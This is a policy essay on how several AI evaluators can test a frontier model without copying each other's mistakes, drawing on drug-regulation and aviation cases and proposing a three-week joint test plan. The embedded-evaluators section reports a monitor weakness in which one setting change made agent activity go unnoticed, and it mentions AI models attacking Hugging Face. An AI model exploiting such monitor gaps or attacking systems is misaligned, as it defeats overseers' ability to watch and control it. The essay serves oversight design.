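This can happen even when the second evaluator is diligent. A tester who sees an odd answer from a model, but knows that another institute saw no problem, may reasonably decide that the answer is harmless. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan describes a related effect that psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, in which people assume that nothing is wrong because nobody else looks concerned. The automated grader's verdicts may have influenced reviewers in a similar way in the International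 Network's multilingual exercise.

Early sharing also makes the estimate of missed flaws unreliable. Suppose A shows B its list of 12 flaws, and B confirms all 12, adds 2 of its own and stops. The formula then gives 12 × 14 / 12, or 14 flaws in total, so the evaluators would be confident that they had found every flaw even though B's search was not independent of A's.

This objection applies to careless sharing, and evaluators can meet it by recording their findings before they compare them. They can still share some information before then. If one team learns that the developer has supplied a version with broken tools, it should tell the others at once so they don't waste time on it. It can do that without saying which dangers it has found. Waiting can do harm when a finding is urgent, so an evaluator that discovers a serious flaw in a model already on the market should tell the developer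 straight away, even if that spoils the comparison.

### Relaxing because others are checking

Evaluators may also do less careful work if they know that others are testing the same model. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, made this argument about guards at nuclear power stations, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 led many people to call for more of them. Unlike backup pumps, guards can change their behaviour because they know about one another, and each may count on the others to stay alert. Sagan called this "social shirking".

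NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed in 2004, apparently because someone had installed its switches upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in reviews, and none had caught the mistake. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspected that they missed it partly because there were so many of them, but the mistake may simply have been hard to see. Having more than one reviewer may also be part of why Anthropic and Irregular both overlooked the open internet connection.

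Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that there was no public data on how strong the effect is, and that the conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumptions. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn thought it more plausible that each added guard lowers it by a fixed proportion. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds, if the guards otherwise work independently.

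| Guards | Each loses 15 points per added guard | Each loses 15% of what remains | Each loses 5% of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Even on Sagan's assumption, the second guard helps. It is hard to believe that six guards would be useless, and Bunn noted that many facilities around the world employ large numbers of them. Adding guards may even make each one more willing to fight, since guards who think they are hopelessly outnumbered may run away. An evaluator might likewise be more willing to report an unwelcome finding if it expected others to confirm it.

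Three evaluators can each be less careful than a single evaluator and still catch more dangers between them. How much less careful depends on how their findings are combined. Suppose a single evaluator misses 20% of dangers and evaluators' errors are independent. If any alarm stops the release, three evaluators do better than one unless each misses more than 58%, almost three times the single evaluator's rate. With a majority vote, they do better only if each misses less than about 29%. Reduced effort is therefore a much stronger objection to majority voting than to letting any evaluator raise the alarm, though shared blind spots would narrow the margin under either rule.

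Ghaffarzadegan simulated Sagan's ideas and found that shirking made a larger security force inefficient but did not by itself make it worse than a smaller one. Adding guards backfired in the simulation because each new guard might be working for the attackers. The nearest equivalent for AI is the risk that each new evaluator lets a model escape or be stolen. A simulation only works out the consequences of its assumptions and can't show how real guards behave.

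Sagan also warned that people take more risks when they believe they have a backup. He cited the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after two rubber seals failed in the cold. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes his account of the night before the launch, when worried managers dropped their objections after an official reminded them of the second seal. Other writers blame pressure to launch or the organisation's habits. But a developer could easily reason as those managers did and cut its own testing because two governments will test the model anyway.

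A joint assessment doesn't remove either problem. A developer might rely on it even more heavily, because it looks final. Each member of a joint team of twelve specialists can also leave the dull work to someone else, and a single report may not show who did what. With separate reports, readers can at least see which institute missed a flaw that another found. The Gujarat auditors became more accurate when someone repeated a random fifth of their readings. Governments could try the same with AI evaluators by having another team repeat a random sample of their tests, including those in which they found nothing.

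## Arrangements that combine separate and joint work

Evaluators can share some parts of an assessment and keep others separate. Two institutes could share a secure building but keep their questions secret from each other, or use the same questions and grade the answers separately.

### Pooling by part of the work

Pooling saves something different in each part of a test, and it also spreads a different kind of error.

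| Part of the work | What pooling gains | What can go wrong for everyone at once |
|---|---|---|
| Access | One contract and one set of instructions | The developer supplies a faulty or restricted version |
| Secure facilities | One guarded site, fewer copies of the model | A break-in or a bad connection halts all testing |
| Test items | Comparable scores, lower development costs | A danger is missing from the tests, or the answers leak |
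| Elicitation | Every team gets the best technique | Every team gives up at the same point |
| Grading | One set of rules, one panel of experts | The same harmful answers pass as harmless |
| Interpretation | Specialists can correct one another | One mistaken idea of what is dangerous prevails |
| Verdict | A clear decision and someone to answer for it | Nobody is left to catch a mistake |

Evaluators can share access and facilities fairly safely, because teams in the same building can still look for different things. Sharing these costs also makes an extra team more worthwhile, according to the earlier cost-error formula. In case the early version was faulty, one evaluator can rerun a few tests on the public model after release and see whether the scores change.

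For elicitation, what matters most is when evaluators share their techniques. They should search for techniques separately at first and share the best ones later in the test, so that they don't all copy the first team's approach.

Evaluators can keep their graders separate and still check whether the graders agree. Suppose institute A reports that a model gave harmful help in 30% of its conversations, and institute B reports 45%. They then exchange transcripts and grade each other's. If A's grader finds harmful help in 31% of B's conversations and B's grader finds it in 44% of A's, the difference between the graders explains nearly all of the gap. Specialists can then read only the answers the graders disagree on. If both graders instead find harmful help in about 30% of A's conversations and 45% of B's, B was better at getting harmful answers out of the model.

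A government has to make one decision about a model, but it can read several interpretations first. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that evaluators should supply evidence and leave regulators, courts and insurers to decide what follows from it. An evaluator that doesn't have to agree on a verdict with others can also report doubts more freely.

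### How Europe and the United States assess medicines

The European Medicines Agency has combined separate and joint work for years. Its committee of national experts chooses two members, the rapporteur and the co-rapporteur, to lead the assessment of each new medicine. Under the timetable in *European Medicines Agency pre-authorisation procedural advice for users of the centralised procedure* (2026), the other members receive the rapporteurs' assessments around day 80. Some of them act as peer reviewers and look especially at points where the two rapporteurs differ. On day 120 the committee sends the company its questions, and the day count pauses until the company answers. The rapporteurs then write a joint report, due on day 157, and the committee gives its opinion by day 210.

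The two assessments have not always been separate. In May 2021, when the agency's experts were busy with COVID-19 work, the co-rapporteur stopped writing a full report on most new medicines and instead wrote a critique of the rapporteur's report, due 15 days later. The co-rapporteur still wrote a full report for COVID-19 products, advanced therapies such as gene therapy, very complex applications and re-examinations. The agency also dropped its peer reviewers, according to Palmi and Castelnovo's *Additional measures to allow experts to focus on COVID-19 activities*.

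Palmi and Castelnovo called these measures temporary. In the 2026 timetable, both rapporteurs again report at about day 80, which suggests that separate reports have returned, although the wording could also describe a single report. For veterinary medicines, EMA's *Recommended submission dates* (2024) schedules the co-rapporteur's comments for about two weeks after the rapporteur's report.

When EMA ran short of experts, it sought fewer second opinions and kept them for cases where a mistake seemed most likely or most harmful. AI evaluators will probably face the same shortage and could do likewise. A model that may help someone make a pathogen could get two full assessments, while a minor update could get one assessment and a critique of it.

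Europe and the United States also assess the same medicines separately. Kashoki and colleagues, officials at EMA and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), compared the two agencies' decisions on 107 applications from 2014 to 2016. The agencies agreed on 91% of their first decisions, and on 98% once companies had resubmitted applications or asked for a re-examination, as the lawyer Paquet reports. In eight cases the FDA at first declined a medicine that EMA approved, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists, and in one case the reverse happened. The agencies' final decisions differed on two medicines, corifollitropin alfa and ataluren, which EMA approved and the FDA did not.

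The 91% agreement doesn't show how often both agencies were right, partly because agencies that approve most applications will often agree by chance. If each approved 90% of applications at random, they would agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The agencies also talk to each other a great deal. In its summary of the study, EMA describes joint working groups and parallel advice to companies, and suggests that this contact may have brought the agencies' thinking closer together.

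Kashoki and colleagues also looked at cases in which the FDA and EMA approved a medicine on different terms or for different patients. The most common reason was that the agencies reached different conclusions about how well the medicine worked. The next most common was that they had seen different clinical data. Companies usually applied to the FDA first, so EMA often saw an extra trial or longer-term results from the same trial, and in those cases it was more likely to grant a standard approval or approve a broader use.

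Regulators can also disagree when they have the same evidence. *FDA first to global follow-on* examined cancer medicines that the FDA had approved through faster procedures and other regulators approved later. In 19 of 28 European decisions, the EMA relied on the same main trials as the FDA but differed in at least one part of its analysis. Two institutes could similarly read the same transcripts from an AI model and disagree about how dangerous the model is, so pooling the testing would not necessarily eliminate second opinions.

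The comparison with AI fails in several ways. Drug regulators mostly judge trials that the company has run, so a hidden flaw in a trial can mislead both agencies. AI evaluators run their own tests, which gives them more chances to catch a developer's mistakes but also more ways to make mistakes themselves. Drug regulators also have far more time. EMA says it takes up to 210 days, excluding the time a company spends answering questions, and that a planned reform will reduce the limit to 180. A developer may release three new models in that time. Above all, a company can't sell a medicine without approval, while most AI evaluators can't stop a release.

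### How regulators relied on one check of the Boeing 737 MAX

In aviation, many countries long relied on the manufacturer's home country to do most of the checking. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approved it the same month, relying largely on the American work under a bilateral agreement. The FAA had delegated much of that work to Boeing employees.

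The aircraft had new software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high. MCAS used one sensor at a time, so a single faulty reading could trigger it repeatedly. This contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

The FAA then set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel with experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. It reported in October 2019 that Boeing's certification documents had scattered information about MCAS instead of presenting it as one complete function, and that the FAA knew too little to judge independently whether Boeing had checked it properly. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did the delegated work. It thought FAA specialists would probably have examined MCAS more closely if they had understood it fully.

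Several authorities had approved the aircraft, but this protected passengers little more than a single approval would have. If the FAA didn't understand MCAS, a foreign regulator that relied on the FAA was unlikely to find the fault. Another review of the same documents might not have helped either, because someone needed to examine how the whole system behaved when a sensor failed.

EASA changed its approach after the second crash. It refused to leave approval of Boeing's changes to the FAA, reviewed the flight controls well beyond MCAS, and flew its own tests in September 2020. It let the aircraft return in January 2021, ten weeks after the United States did, but set some conditions of its own. For example, it allowed pilots to silence a false stall warning by pulling a circuit breaker, and at first it barred the aircraft from some high-precision approaches.

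AI evaluators could copy this kind of selective checking. An institute might accept a foreign partner's results on routine tests but insist on its own tests of anything new, such as a model's ability to run other agents. The institute would need to know what is new, which the FAA didn't in the case of MCAS.

An aircraft is much easier to check than a frontier model. Engineers can list its parts and work out what happens when each one fails, but nobody can list everything a model might do. Regulators could also ground every 737 MAX while they investigated, whereas nobody could take every copy of an open-weight model out of use. EASA had the legal power to demand its own review, while UK AISI needs a developer's consent.

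### Four ways for evaluators to work together

In the arrangement closest to EMA's, each evaluator writes its own assessment before they all meet to reconcile them. Kalkar and colleagues would have an evaluator record its question, methods and the model version in a plan before testing starts, and explain any later change. The evaluator would also report which findings came from planned tests and which from later exploration. Readers could then tell if an evaluator had changed its method after seeing another's result. This arrangement protects best against copied mistakes, but it is slow and needs several complete teams. A small institute may also give way to a larger one in the joint meeting, so the original reports should stay on file.

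Evaluators can also share facilities and keep their tests private. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes a similar arrangement in bank supervision, where a bank under inspection by the European Central Bank must give inspectors a lockable room and read-only access to its systems. An AI evaluator working on a developer's computers faces a further risk, that the developer might record the questions and train its next model on them, so a neutral site would be safer.

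The Federation of American Scientists points out that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, already have secure buildings and technical staff. These centres depend on government money, so they would be less convincing as a check on the government. A fault at a shared site can also affect everyone who uses it, as Irregular's open internet connection showed.

A cheaper arrangement is for one evaluator to lead and another to challenge its work. With twelve specialists, eight might test the model while four challenge their findings by reading the logs, looking for broken tasks and repeating the most important results. The challengers would be good at finding errors in the lead team's tests but worse at noticing dangers that team hadn't considered, because they would start from its work. To counter this, they could spend their first few days testing the model before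 opening the lead team's report.

The lead evaluator should not be able to choose its challenger or stop the challenge. Kalkar and colleagues propose reserving money for repeat tests, which neither the original evaluator nor the companies paying for it could block. Similarly, when a company contests an EMA opinion, the committee appoints different rapporteurs to re-examine the same data.

Finally, evaluators can all repeat a few of the same test items, which is cheap and fits with any other arrangement. The number of attempts determines how small a disagreement they can detect. Suppose two evaluators each make n attempts in total at the same items, and the model succeeds about half the time. If the attempts are independent, chance alone will usually keep the gap between their success rates below

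1.96 × √(0.5/n)

If each evaluator makes 25 attempts, chance alone could produce a gap of about 28 percentage points between their results, so only a very large disagreement would stand out. With 100 attempts each, such as ten attempts at each of ten items, the figure falls to about 14 points. A gap larger than that would suggest a real difference in setup or grading. Both evaluators could still be wrong when their results are close, because they might share a fault.

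### Licensed private evaluators

Some proposals would have private evaluators compete. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed "regulatory markets", in which a government sets the required results and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, which would compete to find better and cheaper methods. The government could withdraw the licence of any regulator that failed to achieve the results.

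A market in which AI companies hire their own regulators could well produce more varied methods than one government body would. But if each company hires a single regulator, each model still gets only one assessment, so even with ten regulators in the market, there might be nobody to catch a mistake about a particular model. The government could fix this by sending a second regulator to repeat some of the tests.

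Independent verification organisations, or IVOs, are a similar idea that American lawmakers have taken up. An IVO is a licensed expert body that checks whether an AI system meets set requirements. Kalkar and colleagues list several laws and bills:

- California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets organisations apply to the state for IVO status but doesn't require developers to use them.
- Connecticut passed a law in May that starts a trial with up to five IVOs.
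- The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July, would require very large developers to undergo an assessment every six months by an IVO licensed through the Commerce Department.

Illinois has gone further than California or Connecticut. Its SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to have an outside audit every year from 2028. Auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers. But the law, as quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, requires an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section". Those requirements include publishing a framework that explains, among other things, how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. An auditor may therefore be able to check compliance without running its own tests on any model.

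The yearly schedule is also slow. Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between model releases at leading companies, so there would be about one audit for every six releases. A yearly audit could still reveal careless habits that last for years, such as ignoring warnings from testers, but it would be a poor way to find out whether a model about to be released can break into a network.

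What an audit can establish also depends on how much the auditor has to trust the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. Auditors rely more on what the company tells them at the lower levels, and they can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so an honest and competent Illinois audit in 2028 could still miss something the company had hidden.

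Kalkar and colleagues object that companies choose and pay most of their evaluators. They propose a compulsory fund that companies would pay into. Its administrator would choose the evaluators and pay them for completed work regardless of their findings, which the administrator would not see. A company could object that an evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but it couldn't pick a replacement. This would solve much of the problem of developers shopping for a lenient evaluator. Some of the group work for organisations that might receive money from such a fund, but the Gujarat trial supports their case for not letting companies choose the evaluators they pay for.

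They also worry about who decides what evaluators test for. They report that Anthropic has shown Congress a draft bill under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophe, such as an attack that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Evaluators working to that threshold might pay little attention to a model that gives thousands of people bad medical advice. Developers who help set the threshold could therefore shape the results without interfering in the tests.

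In another objection, which concerns shared mistakes, Kalkar and colleagues cite research by Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva, who found that many evaluators move in the same social and professional circles as developers' staff and think about risk in similar ways. Ten licensed firms could hire from the same small group and look for the same dangers. Kalkar and colleagues want more varied teams that include people who know the schools, hospitals or communities where a system will be used.

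One of their remedies could make the problem worse. They want a standards body to approve testing methods, and licensed evaluators to use validated methods as these emerge. That would help keep out careless firms, but if every firm had to use the same methods, competition would add little protection against shared errors. A better rule would require the approved method for part of each assessment and let the evaluator decide how to use the rest of the time.

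### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer's offices, with much the same access as its employees. METR was the first to do this, at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that METR found several previously unknown weaknesses. One was that changing a single software setting made the system mislabel an agent's activity, so the monitors ignored it. METR said the flaw would have been very hard to spot without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

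METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI to investigate its models' attack on Hugging Face. They had planned on two days, but OpenAI agreed to more visits when questions remained. They still could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There were so many records that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

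Embedded evaluators can therefore find faults that outside testers would miss, and in September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host them. But these evaluators depend heavily on the company. Kalkar and colleagues argue that tensions over publishing findings already threaten the evaluators' independence, and that working on a company's terms narrows the questions they ask. Evaluators who work alongside a company's engineers every day may also become reluctant to embarrass them.

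*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes several safeguards. Evaluators would rotate, wait before taking a job at a company they had assessed, and have colleagues outside the company review their findings. They would publish a detailed report at least every quarter, and the company could remove sensitive information from it but not bad news. Long-term access is workable in principle, since nuclear plants and the largest banks in the United States already have resident inspectors, though those inspectors work for regulators with legal powers.

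The paper also mentions contracts that let a developer withdraw before the findings are published. Such a clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would weaken the arrangement, because a company could leave whenever the findings were unfavorable. If developers insist on the clause, the evaluator should at least be free to announce that the company withdrew.

Embedding evaluators inside AI developers works best alongside outside tests. METR took part in the assessments at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so anything it tends to overlook could go unnoticed at both. An outside evaluator with its own tasks could find harm that a broken monitor had missed. An embedded evaluator could then trace the cause, which the outside evaluator would struggle to do.

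### A plan for a three-week test

Suppose two government institutes, A and B, and one nonprofit have 15 working days to test an unreleased model. Each has four specialists, for a total of 180 days of staff time. If a specialist costs $350,000 a year, as IFP estimates for CAISI, and works 230 days, the staff would cost about $270,000, and computing would be extra. The nonprofit's share comes from a common fund that the developer doesn't control.

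Two evaluators cover each subject, using different methods:

| Subject | Main evaluator | Second evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Institute A attacks simulated networks with many automated runs | The nonprofit's experts guide the model by hand on fewer, longer tasks |
| Biology and chemistry | Institute B's cleared specialists question the model themselves | Institute A uses a large private set of questions and has people check a sample of the answers |
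| The model's tendencies | The nonprofit reads the model's reasoning during long tasks | Institute B puts the model in simulated situations that tempt it to cheat |

The nonprofit doesn't test biology, so it needs no secret information about weapons. The two institutes can share classified findings with each other and give the nonprofit only an overall rating.

Before the test, all three evaluators sign the same contract with the developer and record their plans. They agree on ten short common tasks and keep their other tests private. They also choose three outside specialists to settle disputes, none of whom has worked for the developer or any of the evaluators in the past year. At least one of the specialists has clearance to see classified evidence.

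| Working days | What happens | What the evaluators share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each evaluator checks its internet connections and model version | Technical faults |
| 1–7 | They test separately, and each tries the ten common tasks ten times | Technical faults and urgent dangers only |
| 8 | They file their reports in the morning and exchange them in the afternoon | All findings and logs, except classified details |
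| 9–12 | They repeat one another's alarms and work together on the hardest tasks | Everything they are cleared to see |
| 13 | The three specialists consider any remaining disputes | The evidence from each side |
| 14–15 | The evaluators write a joint report with separate conclusions, and the developer checks it for errors and trade secrets | The final report |

The separate phase takes 84 of the 180 specialist days. If a model reaches a real company's computers during this phase, the evaluator stops the run and alerts everyone affected.

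On day 8 the evaluators first compare their scores on the common tasks. With 100 attempts each, a gap of more than about 14 points between any two evaluators would need an explanation. For each subject, they then count the flaws that both of its evaluators found, which roughly indicates how many both missed. They also exchange a sample of transcripts and grade them.

Suppose institute A reports that the model failed to take over a company network in all 20 attempts, while the nonprofit reports 3 successes in 10. They would settle it in this order:

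1. They confirm that both tested the same model version and that neither test had a technical fault.
2. Each reads the other's transcripts, to see whether the three successes were real.
3. Institute A repeats the nonprofit's test with the nonprofit's tools and limits. If the model succeeds, the report says that it can do the task.
4. They change one setting at a time to find out why A's test missed it. If A had stopped each attempt after 10 million tokens and the nonprofit had allowed 50 million, they would start with that limit.
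5. If A can't repeat the result by day 12, the dispute goes to the three specialists.

The specialists may decide that the evidence supports the alarm, that it doesn't, or that there isn't enough evidence to tell. They can't remove the nonprofit's finding from the report, and the other two evaluators can't overrule it by vote. If the possible harm is severe and the answer is still unclear, the evaluators recommend that the developer treat the model as dangerous until someone tests it again. They can't enforce this recommendation unless the law gives one of them that power.

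Some disagreements are about what a result means. Both institutes might accept that the model gives useful laboratory advice 30% of the time, yet disagree about whether that would help a novice make a weapon. More test runs wouldn't settle this, so each institute writes a page explaining its view and what evidence would change it, and the government official who receives the report decides.

The plan's seven days may be too few to find a capability that takes weeks of elicitation. The plan also requires a developer to give all three evaluators access on the same day, which the American request to withhold models from UK AISI would have made impossible. But because two evaluators cover each subject, every subject would still have at least one if any single evaluator were lost, and the report would list the subjects that had only one.
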